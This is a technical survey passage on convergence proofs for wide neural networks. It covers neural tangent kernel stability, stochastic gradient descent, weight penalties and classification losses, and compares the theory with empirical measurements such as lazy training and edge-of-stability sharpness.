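The last term shrinks as the width grows, but the first term does not, because ∇g has length of order 1 at every width. L therefore stays of order 1, and widening the network no longer makes q small.

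Liu and colleagues handle such networks by bounding the kernel of g with the small-Hessian argument and then passing the bound through σ. Their Theorem 3 covers any smooth transformation Φ of the n outputs. If Φ′ is its n × n matrix of derivatives, the new kernel is Φ′K_g(Φ′)ᵀ. For every unit vector u,

uᵀΦ′K_g(Φ′)ᵀu ≥ μ‖(Φ′)ᵀu‖² ≥ μρ²,

where μ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of K_g over the ball and ρ is a lower bound on the singular values of Φ′. When σ acts on each output separately, Φ′ is diagonal, and ρ is the smallest |σ′| at any output that occurs in the ball.

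With a tanh output, the kernel can change a lot without becoming singular. Suppose the output starts at 0 and must reach 0.9. The slope of tanh falls from 1 to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The kernel entry for that example scales with the square of the slope, so it falls to about 3.6% of its initial value, however wide the network is.

For tanh, the ball condition also limits the targets. With one training example, an infinitely wide g is linear in its weights, and the problem reduces to the model f(θ) = tanh θ, started at 0. On a ball of radius R the smallest slope is α = 1/cosh²R, and the product Rα = R/cosh²R is at most 0.448, so the ball condition covers only targets below 0.448, although gradient flow reaches every target below 1. More width does not raise this limit, but the integrated bound does, because the integral of the slope from 0 to R is tanh R. If the slope of σ has a positive lower bound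 everywhere, as for a smooth version of leaky ReLU, a large enough ball covers every target.

A narrow layer also prevents the Hessian from shrinking. Let h = g ∘ f, where the lower part f feeds the upper part g through a bottleneck. By Proposition 4 of Liu and colleagues, the kernel of h equals the kernel of g, evaluated on the inputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), plus a positive semidefinite matrix that comes from the weights of f. The smallest eigenvalue of h's kernel is therefore at least that of g's, so the kernel of h stays well conditioned if f keeps the training examples far enough apart for g to distinguish them.

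Their example has a single neuron between two wide models, each a sum of random sines and cosines with trainable coefficients. At infinite width, entry (i, j) of the kernel of g is exp(−n²Δ²/2), where Δ is the gap between f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ). If every gap is at least √(2 ln(2n − 2))/n, which is 0.033 for n = 100, the off-diagonal entries of each row sum to at most ½, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least ½.

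The example's argument that the gaps stay this large needs a correction. The coefficients of f have standard deviation 10R, where R is the radius of the ball, and the claim that all gaps then exceed 2R with probability at least 0.96 is wrong. The values f(xᵢ) also have standard deviation 10R, but 100 numbers that are all at least 2R apart span at least 198R, almost 20 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 20n²R, the claim follows from a union bound over all pairs. Moving the coefficients by R can close a gap by at most √2R, so a gap of at least 0.58R remains throughout the ball, and the example's conclusion holds.

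### Convolutional and residual networks

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend their Hessian bound to convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position, and to residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output. The bound still has the form R^(3(D−1))/√m, so the width requirement is again of order nR^(6D−4)/λ². For a convolutional network, m is the smallest number of channels in any hidden layer, and the final layer is linear with a separate weight for every channel and position. The theorem assumes smooth activations, standard normal initial weights and a positive definite kernel at θ₀.

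Skip connections do not improve the bound, and the power of R in the bound still grows with depth. The skip connections defined in the appendix also include the first and last layers, which would force the input, hidden layers and output to have the same size. Residual networks in practice need ordinary first and last layers.

### What softmax attention adds

A self-attention head, the main component of a transformer, takes a matrix Z whose columns are token vectors and computes VZ softmax(ZᵀWZ), with trainable matrices V and W. The entries of ZᵀWZ are scores, and softmax turns each column of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose no token vector is longer than B. A change ΔW in W changes each score by at most B²‖ΔW‖. If every score in a column changes by at most t, the resulting weights change by at most t in total, however many tokens there are. Each column of the output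 therefore changes by at most

‖V‖B³‖ΔW‖.

This bound does not depend on the sequence length, but it grows with ‖V‖. Since V is also trained, the derivative with respect to W is unbounded over the whole weight space. On a ball around the initial weights, ‖V‖ is bounded and the derivatives are Lipschitz. Attention also amplifies changes from earlier layers. If every token vector moves by a small distance t, the output moves by up to about ‖V‖(1 + 2‖W‖B²)t, so a layer-by-layer proof must bound the norms of the token vectors as well as the weights.

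The ball argument still works for a single attention layer if its output is a sum of M heads with fixed signs and a factor 1/√M. The heads share no weights, so the Hessian has one block per head. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian of any such sum of smooth sub-models is of order 1/√M. On a ball, this bound holds for attention heads up to logarithmic factors, so on the order of n²/λ² heads are enough for q ≤ 1/4. The argument assumes that the kernel at θ₀ is positive definite, which requires a separate proof.

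For complete transformers, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*, average the M heads and let both M and the depth tend to infinity. With a small enough weight decay, gradient flow then reaches a global minimum, and the proof allows softmax. They train on a distribution of sequences instead of n examples, so the theorem gives no width in terms of n, and it does not keep the weights near θ₀. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires large width in only one feedforward block near the output, but proves convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, which need not be a global minimum.

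### Fixed width and linearly independent inputs

Chatterjee satisfies the ball condition with hidden layers of any fixed width, but the n training inputs must be linearly independent, so their dimension d must be at least n. The activations are smooth, strictly increasing and zero at zero.

The lower bound on the kernel comes from the first layer. The derivative of the output at input x with respect to the incoming weights of first-layer neuron k is gₖ(x)x, where gₖ(x) is the sum of the products of weights and slopes along all paths from that neuron to the output. The neuron therefore contributes a matrix with entries gₖ(xᵢ)gₖ(xⱼ)(xᵢ · xⱼ) to the kernel. By the calculation used for nonlinear outputs, the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least the smallest gₖ(xᵢ)² times the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products xᵢ · xⱼ. The latter eigenvalue is positive when the inputs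 are linearly independent.

Chatterjee initializes the first layer at zero and all later weights at positive values. This keeps gₖ positive, and larger output weights increase gₖ without increasing the initial error. The weights between the first and the output layer start at δ or more, and the ball has radius δ/2, so they stay at δ/2 or more throughout the ball. The criterion then holds if every output weight is at least an explicit constant A₀.

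With 100 orthonormal inputs, targets of ±1 and one tanh hidden layer, the formula gives A₀ ≈ 32 for ten hidden neurons and A₀ ≈ 97 for one. Adding a second hidden layer of ten neurons, with all weights between the two hidden layers starting at 0.5, raises A₀ to about 5,400. The proof must then cover inputs to the second layer as large as 3.7, where the slope of tanh is only 0.002. Larger output weights also require smaller steps, and the theorem gives no single step size that works however large those weights are.

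Chatterjee tested this kind of initialization on networks with two hidden layers of five neurons and a smooth leaky ReLU. With positive initial weights, the loss fell at a steady exponential rate, while standard random initialization did not consistently reach zero error. However, the output weights started at 1, below A₀, which always exceeds 1, so the experiment supports the choice of initial weights but does not test the theorem.

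A companion theorem guarantees convergence from random Gaussian initial weights if every weight after the first layer falls between 2M and 3M, for some M of at least 1, and the first-layer weights are small enough. For the network shape in the experiment, 30 weights must fall in this range. With the usual variance of 1/5, each weight does so with probability at most 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the probability that the guarantee applies is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

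## What changes with noisy gradients, weight penalties and classification losses?

The proofs so far mostly assume that every step uses the exact gradient of the square loss, with no penalty on the weights. In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from a few examples, often includes weight decay, and uses a logistic or cross-entropy loss for classifiers. Each of these differences changes the role of the ball in the proof.

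### Noisy gradients

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent picks one training example i at random for each step and updates

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η rᵢ∇fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the output on that example and rᵢ its residual. On average this step is 1/n of the full gradient step. But a step that helps one example can hurt others, and an unlucky sequence of examples may raise the total error many times in a row and carry the weights out of the ball.

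If a linear model fits all the data at θ*, then rᵢ = ∇fᵢ · (θ − θ*), and a step of size up to 2/‖∇fᵢ‖² never increases the distance to θ*, whichever example is used. For a nonlinear model the equality is only approximate, and the error can exceed rᵢ when rᵢ is small, so a step can increase the distance. General proofs therefore work with averages.

The simplest such proof bounds the expected path length. Suppose that in the ball the singular values of J lie between α and β and every row of J has length at most B. For small enough steps, the expected squared error shrinks by the factor 1 − ηα²/(2n) per step. Each step has expected length at most ηB‖r‖/√n, so the steps taken before the run leaves the ball, if it ever does, have expected total length at most 4√n B‖r₀‖/α². By Markov's inequality, the path is longer than 1/δ times this bound with probability at most δ. A ball of radius 4√n B‖r₀‖/(δα²)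 therefore contains the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and colleagues use this type of argument for stochastic gradient descent in their 2021 paper.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need a smaller ball. Their Theorem 3.1 uses the radius ν‖r₀‖/α, with ν at least 3, and guarantees that the weights never leave the ball with probability at least

1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p).

With many weights, the factor (β/α)^(1/p) is close to 1. For n = 100, α = 1 and B = 2, this radius is one-twentieth of the radius from Markov's inequality at the same failure probability.

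### The martingale argument

The deterministic proof shows that a weighted sum of path length and error never increases. The natural counterpart for random steps is

cα‖θ − θ₀‖ + ‖r‖,

for some constant c, and one would like to show that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. Probabilists call such a sequence a supermartingale. If it is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C.

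This fails near θ₀ unless c is very small. At θ₀, every step increases the distance from θ₀ by its full length, whatever its direction, and the average increase can be of order η‖r‖β/√n. The error falls on average by only about (η/4n)‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖, which can be smaller than the increase in distance by a factor of order √n. Further away, steps in different directions largely cancel, and the distance grows on average by at most (2η/n)‖Jᵀr‖.

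Oymak and Soltanolkotabi therefore measure the distance to many anchor points around θ₀ instead of to θ₀ alone. They use at least √n β/α anchors, spaced at least ‖r₀‖/α apart, in a ball of radius about 1.25‖r₀‖/α. The weights can be very close to only one anchor at a time, so averaging over all anchors dilutes its bad contribution. For n = 100 and β/α = 10, this takes 100 anchors, and a ball in at least 100 dimensions has ample room for them. The new quantity is

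V = 12‖r‖ + α × (average distance to the anchors).

On average, one step raises the second term of V by at most (3ηα/n)‖Jᵀr‖ and lowers the first by at least the same amount, because ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖. V is therefore a supermartingale while the weights are in the ball. The proof stops the run when the weights first leave the ball, which is the random version of the first-exit argument.

V starts at about 13‖r₀‖ and is at least about ν‖r₀‖/2 once the weights have moved half the radius. Applying the supermartingale inequality directly gives a failure probability of about 27/ν, so getting the theorem's constant of 4 requires a sharper final step.

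Even with the constant 4, a 99% guarantee requires ν = 400, which makes the radius 100 times the deterministic 4‖r₀‖/α. The condition on the ratio q tightens from 1/16 to 1/1600, and since q falls like 1/√m, the network must be 10,000 times as wide. The step size can be at most α²/(νβ²B²), which is 1/160,000 for α = 1, β = 10 and B = 2. One pass over the data is then guaranteed to lower the squared error by 1/320,000 of its value, compared with 1/400 for a single full-gradient step, which takes about as much computation. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe the two rates as comparable, but they leave out factors of β/α and treat ν as a constant.

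### Noise in continuous time

Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, extend Chatterjee's criterion to noisy training. They replace the random choice of examples by continuous noise:

dθ = −∇ℒ(θ) dt + √η σ(θ) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, and σ(θ) is the square root of the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. They assume that some θ fits every example exactly, so the noise vanishes there and the weights can converge.

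Chatterjee's constant A is the smallest value of ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ in the ball of radius R. Noise adds two constants, both largest values over the ball: N, for tr(σᵀσ)/(4ℒ), measures the size of the noise, and G, for tr(σᵀHσ)/(2ℒ), measures the curvature of the loss in the directions of the noise, with H now the Hessian of the loss. Curvature matters because noise in a valley pushes the weights up its sides and so raises the average loss. Let A′ = A − ηG. If A′ > 0 and ηN ≤ ¼, the probability of leaving the ball is at most

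p = (2/R)√(ℒ(θ₀)/A′) · (1 + √η(√(G/A′) + √N)),

provided that p is below 1. If the weights stay in the ball, they converge to a global minimum there.

Without noise, p is the path-length bound 2√(ℒ(θ₀)/A) divided by the radius, and p < 1 is Chatterjee's criterion. So p does not tend to zero as the noise does. For example, if the radius is twice the path-length bound, p tends to ½, although the noiseless flow never leaves the ball. Lugosi and Nualart suspect that this gap comes from their proof, and conjecture that the true probability of leaving the ball does tend to zero.

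They verify the conditions only for linear networks that start, like Chatterjee's, with a zero first layer and positive weights in the later layers. Large enough output weights and a small enough η then make the probability of convergence as close to 1 as desired. The conditions on N and G remain unchecked for nonlinear networks.

### A penalty towards the initial weights

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues add the penalty ½ρ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the square loss, which keeps the weights in a ball around θ₀ without any condition on the kernel. Gradient flow never increases the total objective, which starts at ½‖r₀‖² because the penalty is zero at θ₀. The penalty therefore never exceeds ½‖r₀‖², so the weights stay within ‖r₀‖/√ρ of θ₀. With ‖r₀‖ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is about 32.

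Convergence still requires control of the curvature. The Hessian of the penalised objective is

JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ + ρI,

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of output i. The first term has no negative eigenvalues. If every Hᵢ has norm at most ε in the ball, the second has norm at most ε√n‖r₀‖, which shrinks with the width. Once it is below ρ/2, the objective is strongly convex in the ball, and the gradient decays at least as fast as e^(−ρt/2). For the two-layer tanh network, where ε is at most 0.77/√m, 100 examples with ‖r₀‖ = 10 and ρ = 0.1 require about 2.4 million neurons.

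Earlier proofs track the training error, which no longer tends to zero when the weights are penalised. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead track the gradient of the penalised objective, and for ρ > 0 they need no positive lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues. They also prove that the network stays within order (log m)ᶜ/√m of its linear approximation at all times. Earlier work with this penalty had assumed this without proof.

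With a weight penalty, the model no longer fits the training targets exactly. In the linear approximation, the final residual is ρ(K + ρI)⁻¹r₀, so a share ρ/(k + ρ) of the initial error remains along a kernel direction with eigenvalue k. For k = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 29%. This can be desirable when the targets are noisy, because the final predictions are those of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression model, with observation noise of variance ρ.

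### Extending the loss beyond the ball

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so the ball it provides is centred at the origin. Choi, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, use such a ball for a model that predicts the next token of a text from the current token alone. Each of the V tokens has an input vector and an output vector, both of dimension d < V. The predicted probabilities are the softmax of the inner products between these vectors. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus ½ρ‖θ‖² by gradient descent, with a little Gaussian noise in every step.

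The cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the true next-token distribution, so the objective is at least that entropy plus ½ρ‖θ‖². It therefore exceeds its initial value by at least 4 once ‖θ‖ is beyond some radius. For true distributions like those in their experiments, this radius is at least about 14 times the length of the initial weight vector, so the bound still allows the weights to move far from where they started.

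Inside the ball, the gradient and the Hessian are Lipschitz. But the theorem on noisy gradient descent that Choi and colleagues apply, by Chi Jin and co-authors, assumes this on the whole space. They therefore define a second objective, which equals the original F inside the ball and

F(s(‖θ‖) · θ/‖θ‖)

outside it. The smooth function s leaves lengths up to the radius unchanged and levels off slightly above it. Every point outside the ball thus takes its value from a point in a thin shell around it. The new function is smooth everywhere with known constants, and its values outside the ball are still at least 4 above the initial value.

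If the algorithm runs on both functions with the same initial weights and noise, the two runs coincide as long as the second stays in the ball. Jin's theorem applies to the second run wherever it goes, and shows that the objective is unlikely to rise by more than a small amount. With high probability, the second run therefore never reaches the high values outside the ball, so the two runs are identical. This avoids the circularity that the first-exit argument has to break. The same bound also makes a single long step out of the ball unlikely, because the step would end at a high value.

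The extension preserves smoothness but not the PL inequality. Far outside the ball, the new function is constant along each ray from the origin, so its gradient can vanish where the loss is large. A global theorem that needs the PL inequality would therefore not apply. Jin's theorem needs only smoothness and guarantees that the iterates visit points with a tiny gradient and no strongly negative curvature. Choi and colleagues prove that the model predicts well at every such point in the ball. If d is at least of order √V, then with high probability every iterate after the first 1/d of training has less than 1/8 of the excess loss of a uniform guess.

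All 135 runs of this model in the experiments met that level, and removing the noise made little difference. However, the theory's step size is at most of order d⁻⁹, which is below 10⁻¹³ for d = 32, and the experiments with 128 tokens used a step size of 32.

### Classification drives the weights to infinity

For a label y = ±1 and network output f, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). On any ball of weights, the outputs are bounded in absolute value by some M, so the loss is at least log(1 + e^(−M)), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for M = 10. Gradient descent can therefore drive the loss to zero only if the weights eventually leave every ball. If the network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging its output weights lowers the loss towards zero.

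With the logistic loss, the weight can eventually leave every fixed ball around its starting point, but slowly. For the model f = θ with one example of label 1, started at θ = 0, gradient flow satisfies θ + e^θ = 1 + t, so the weight is about 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time one million. The PL inequality also fails, because for large θ the gradient is about as large as the loss, so ½‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ is about ℒ/2, which tends to zero. The loss falls like 1/t instead of exponentially.

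A theorem can still cover training up to a fixed time or a target loss, with a ball large enough for that time. To find its radius, one can compare the weights with a nearby point θ* where the loss is already small. If the loss were convex, then for step sizes up to 1/S

‖θₖ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₖ − θ*‖² − 2η(ℒ(θₖ₊₁) − ℒ(θ*)).

Let ρ* = ‖θ* − θ₀‖, and suppose ηTℒ(θ*) ≤ ρ*². Summing over T steps gives ‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ 3ρ*², so the weights stay within about 2.7ρ* of θ₀. The loss falls at every step, so the same sum also gives ℒ(θ_T) ≤ 1.5ρ*²/(ηT). This argument doesn't need a lower bound on the singular values of J.

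*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) proves a version for deep networks with smooth activations. Because the logistic loss is at least as large as the absolute value of its derivative, the Hessian of the training loss has no eigenvalue below −εℒ, where ε again bounds the Hessians of the outputs. The training loss therefore becomes closer to convex as it decreases. The theorem gives ℒ(θ_T) ≤ 4ρ*²/(ηT), with a constant only slightly worse than in the convex case.

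The same estimate gives the required width. Over a distance R, the lack of convexity adds an error of about εR² times the loss. For a network with D layers, ε is of order R^(3(D−1))/√m, so this error is a small fraction of the loss if m is at least of order R^(6D−2). Equivalently, the weights may move a distance of order m^(1/(6D−2)), whereas many earlier results allow only a constant distance. The gain is modest because, for D = 3, doubling the distance takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the width. The constants are also large. The theorem requires m ≥ 4b²(6ρ*)^(6D−2), where b depends only on the depth, so for two layers and ρ* = 1 the minimum width is about 240 million times b².

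### Margins and small widths

The theorem is most useful when a good θ* lies close to θ₀, and a margin assumption guarantees this. Suppose that moving from θ₀ along some unit vector v in weight space changes every output in the direction of its label at a rate of at least γ, which means that a linear classifier on the gradients ∇fᵢ(θ₀) separates the data with margin γ. Moving a distance ρ* along v raises every yᵢfᵢ by about γρ*, so the loss falls to about e^(−γρ*). A distance of about log(T)/γ is therefore enough to reach a loss of 1/T.

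Because this distance is only logarithmic in T, a width polynomial in log(n)/γ is enough for about n steps. According to Taheri and colleagues, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed that a width of order 1/γ⁸, up to powers of log n, is enough for two-layer networks, and Chen and colleagues (2021) extended this result to deep networks. By contrast, the square-loss bounds need a radius of ‖r₀‖/α, which grows at least like √n for typical targets.

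The margin assumption is weaker than a positive smallest kernel eigenvalue λ. Choosing v along JᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the label vector, gives a margin γ of at least √(λ/n). With n = 100 and λ = 0.25, that is 0.05. If the margin is no larger than this bound, 1/γ grows like √n and the width is again polynomial in n. The small widths therefore depend on labels that the initial gradients can separate with a large margin.

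A short distance also helps limit the loss on new data. Taheri and colleagues bound the expected gap between test and training loss by 9ρ*²(g + ¼)²/n, where g bounds the length of the output's gradient at θ₀. The bound does not grow with width, but g can grow exponentially with depth.

### The kernel in long classification runs

These theorems fix the number of steps before choosing the width, and the order matters. Take a two-layer linear network f = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖbₖ with one example of label 1 and the logistic loss. Its tangent kernel is K = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/m, and gradient flow satisfies

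K² = K₀² + 4(f² − f₀²)/m,

where K₀ and f₀ are the initial values. The output grows without limit, so the kernel does too, at every width. No width keeps the kernel close to its initial value for all time.

For standard normal initial weights, K₀ is about 2 and f₀ is of order 1. With m = 10,000, the kernel has grown by only about 0.5% when f reaches 10 and the loss is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. It has grown by 41% when f reaches 100, but by then the loss is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the training time is of order e¹⁰⁰. The kernel in this example is therefore nearly constant over any practical training time, although it eventually diverges.

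## Do trained networks stay inside the ball?

One can check the conditions of the ball argument on a network by measuring how far the weights move, how much the tangent kernel K changes and how fast the curvature of the loss grows. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The one-weight model, for example, reached the target 0.4 although the worst-case condition failed. A network that leaves the ball may therefore still train well, and the measurements test only whether the ball argument explains its success. Most of these measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and were made on networks that are small by 2026 standards.

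### Wide networks close to their linear approximation

In 2019 Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits and measured how far the weights moved. As the width m grew, the change in each weight matrix, relative to its initial norm, fell like 1/√m for the first and last matrices and like 1/m for the matrices between hidden layers.

Both rates correspond to a distance that does not depend on the width, which matches the fixed radius that the theory predicts. In the NTK parameterisation, a matrix between hidden layers has m² entries of size about 1, so its norm is about m and a relative change of order 1/m is an absolute change of order 1. The norm of the first matrix grows only like √m, so a relative change of order 1/√m is also an absolute change of order 1.

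Lee and colleagues also compared networks with their linear approximations at θ₀. One of the networks, a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, was trained by full gradient descent to separate two classes on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The outputs, individual weights, and training and test losses of the two models stayed close throughout. Predictions were more accurate with the network's own kernel at θ₀ than with the infinite-width kernel. Training changed the kernel by about 1/m, whereas the kernel at random weights differs from its limit by order 1/√m, which is about 45 times larger at this width, up to constants.

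A residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer also stayed close to its linear approximation when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with momentum and batches of 8. These widths are far below those in the proofs. In the numerical example with 100 training points, the theorem by Lee and colleagues requires about six billion neurons per layer.

Lee and colleagues chose step sizes small enough for training to follow gradient flow closely. The gap between a network and its linear approximation shrank with the width but grew with the number of training examples. With the cross-entropy loss, the gap became much larger late in training if the two models' outputs had already separated before they began to grow steadily.

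### The kernel with linear and nonlinear outputs

In 2020 Liu and colleagues measured the kernel's largest relative change during training,

max over t of ‖K(θₜ) − K(θ₀)‖_F / ‖K(θ₀)‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 30 to one million neurons, ten times at each width. The data were 60 numbers in three clusters around −10, 0 and 10, one cluster per class. With a linear output layer, the change shrank towards zero as the width grew. With a softmax or a swish (a smooth relative of ReLU) applied to the outputs, it stayed large at every width.

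Liu and colleagues got the linear and softmax results from the same cross-entropy training runs, by computing the kernel before and after the softmax. The weights therefore moved equally far in both cases, so the distance travelled cannot explain the difference. The kernel after the softmax has to change because training stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻⁴. By then the predicted probabilities are almost 0 or 1, where the softmax is nearly flat, so the kernel is close to zero.

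The swish networks also reached a loss below 10⁻⁴, although their kernel changed substantially. The slope of this swish function is zero at about −12.8, so the convergence theorem for outputs whose slope has a positive lower bound does not cover these networks.

Another experiment used a middle layer of 3 to 1,000 neurons between two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each. The change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

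The relative change in K is only an indirect test of the ball condition, which concerns the smallest eigenvalue. If K has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the smaller one can fall to zero, so that the PL inequality no longer holds, while K changes by only 0.01%. K can also change by 100% with the lower bound intact, if the larger eigenvalue doubles. Whittle and colleagues did track the smallest eigenvalue, but on only 16 training points.

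### Accuracy in the lazy regime

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training can explain the accuracy of convolutional networks. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10. To make training lazy, they subtracted the network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by a scale s of up to 10⁷. The accuracy dropped significantly as s increased and then levelled off.

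In a second experiment, they widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18 sevenfold. They trained each network once normally and once with s = 10⁷, and compared the results with published accuracies of linear classifiers on features that are not learned.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
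| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Linear classifier on random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

Chizat and colleagues attribute the low training accuracies to poor conditioning of the linearised model. A large s makes the ratio q small, so gradient flow should fit the data, but the ball argument guarantees convergence only at a rate set by α². If β²/α² were a million, the guaranteed time for the loss to halve would be about 690,000 steps. A network can therefore satisfy the ball condition and still be far from fitting its data when training stops.

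Some of the lost test accuracy may therefore come from unfinished training rather than laziness. Chizat and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues reached 77.4% with a linearised convolutional network designed to avoid the conditioning problem. This is much better than 61.7%, but still below the standard networks and the linear classifiers in the table.

These results do not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that one very wide residual network closely matched its linear approximation. That experiment does not show that a standard network of ordinary width would do the same. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks become lazy, but they argue that the networks that perform well are far from this limit.

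In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), which used 10,000 training examples, leaving the ball helped some architectures and hurt others. Fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training, on CIFAR-10 and on image datasets of digits, letters and clothing. One exception was a version of the digits dataset reduced to ten numbers per image. Convolutional networks with four hidden layers did better when their features changed during training.

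### Depth and the scale of the initial weights

The proofs fix the depth and let the width grow, but in real networks the depth can be a sizeable fraction of the width. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, varied the depth and the variance of the initial weights in tanh and ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. They trained the networks on 128 handwritten digits with a step size of 10⁻⁵, for at most 100,000 steps.

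When the initial variance was large enough for gradients to grow during backpropagation, the kernel changed substantially over training, and it changed more in deeper networks. When the variance was small and gradients shrank, the kernel barely changed at any depth, but most 20-layer networks did not reach a low loss.

The second result is another case where training does not succeed even though the kernel is nearly constant. In deep networks with shrinking gradients, all entries of the kernel become almost equal, so its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. Seleznova and Kutyniok used one step size for all networks, so some of the failed runs may only have been very slow. Networks near the border between the two regimes trained at greater depth, and their kernels changed by well under 100%.

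The kernel at θ₀, the centre of the ball, can also be far from its infinite-width limit. Seleznova and Kutyniok drew 200 sets of random initial weights for each setting and computed the ratio of the mean square of a diagonal kernel entry to the square of its mean. The ratio would be 1 if the entry were always the same. For networks with growing gradients, it rose exponentially with depth divided by width, so the infinite-width calculation does not describe their kernel even at θ₀.

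### Standard architectures

Lee and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the linear regime. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) weakened this case in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, where they tracked the kernel of ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, during training on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the angle between kernels at different times, which ignores changes in overall size. The kernel's direction changed quickly during the first two or three epochs (passes over the data), then kept changing at a slow, steady speed, even when the step size stayed constant.

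Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and then trained only the approximation. Linearizing after three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of three compared with linearizing at θ₀. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs matched the accuracy of 200 epochs of normal training.

Even with a very small step size, normal training gave a lower error in the first few epochs than the linear approximation started at the same point, so large steps were not the only cause of the difference.

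The ball argument works for any starting point, so one could centre the ball on the weights after 30 epochs. But the proofs get their values of α₀ and L from random-matrix calculations, which do not apply to trained weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a sufficiently wide network containing transformer decoders stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights. This is a theorem, not a measurement on an existing language model.

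*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) measures the kernel of a vision transformer on ten fixed training points during 800 epochs. The distance to a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero, and the 10 × 10 matrix looked the same from epoch 219 to the end. The paper presents this as evidence that the kernel stabilises quickly. But the kernel changed a lot in the early phase, which matters most for a ball around the initial weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the 10 × 10 matrix is also only an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue for the whole training set, because adding examples can never raise the smallest eigenvalue.

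### The curvature rises until it reaches 2/η

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which they call the sharpness. In nearly all their networks, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or just above that value.

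One of their examples is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose during almost the whole run but never reached 2/η = 600. With η = 0.01, it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then oscillated with growing amplitude along the direction of greatest curvature, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked. But the run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over longer periods, though not at every step.

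Therefore, even if a step size η is small enough for the sharpness at θ₀, the descent lemma no longer guarantees that the loss decreases once the sharpness has risen to 2/η. Theorems based on the lemma do not cover such a run, even if its loss falls.

The largest allowed step size can change greatly during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 training set with a close approximation of gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. This lowered the step size limit from about 0.32 to about 0.0009. At a step size below the lower limit, training would take at least 16,622 steps. It took 329 steps with η = 0.16, which is half the initial limit and about 180 times the limit at the peak.

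For gradient flow with the square loss and q ≤ ½, the ball argument allows the sharpness to rise at most ninefold. The Jacobian changes by at most α₀ along the path, so its norm at most doubles and the largest eigenvalue of the kernel grows from β₀² to at most 4β₀². The rest of the Hessian has norm at most L‖r₀‖, which is at most ½β₀². The sharpness therefore starts at ½β₀² or more and never exceeds 4.5β₀². In the VGG network it rose by a factor of about 350. The gap is wide, but the comparison is only indicative, because the ninefold limit assumes a smooth network and the VGG network uses ReLU.

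As the theory predicts, the sharpness rose less in wider networks. It also rose less in shallower networks and on easier tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness fell again at the end of training, when the predicted probabilities approached 0 or 1, but the largest eigenvalue of the kernel kept rising.

### Training at the threshold

A simple calculation shows how gradient descent can stay near the threshold 2/η without diverging. Let x be the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature and λ the sharpness, which depends on the other weights. The loss contains a term ½λx², so its gradient contains ½x²∇λ. Although x changes sign at every step, x² does not, so the oscillation steadily pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, more strongly as it grows. Once λ falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can rise again.

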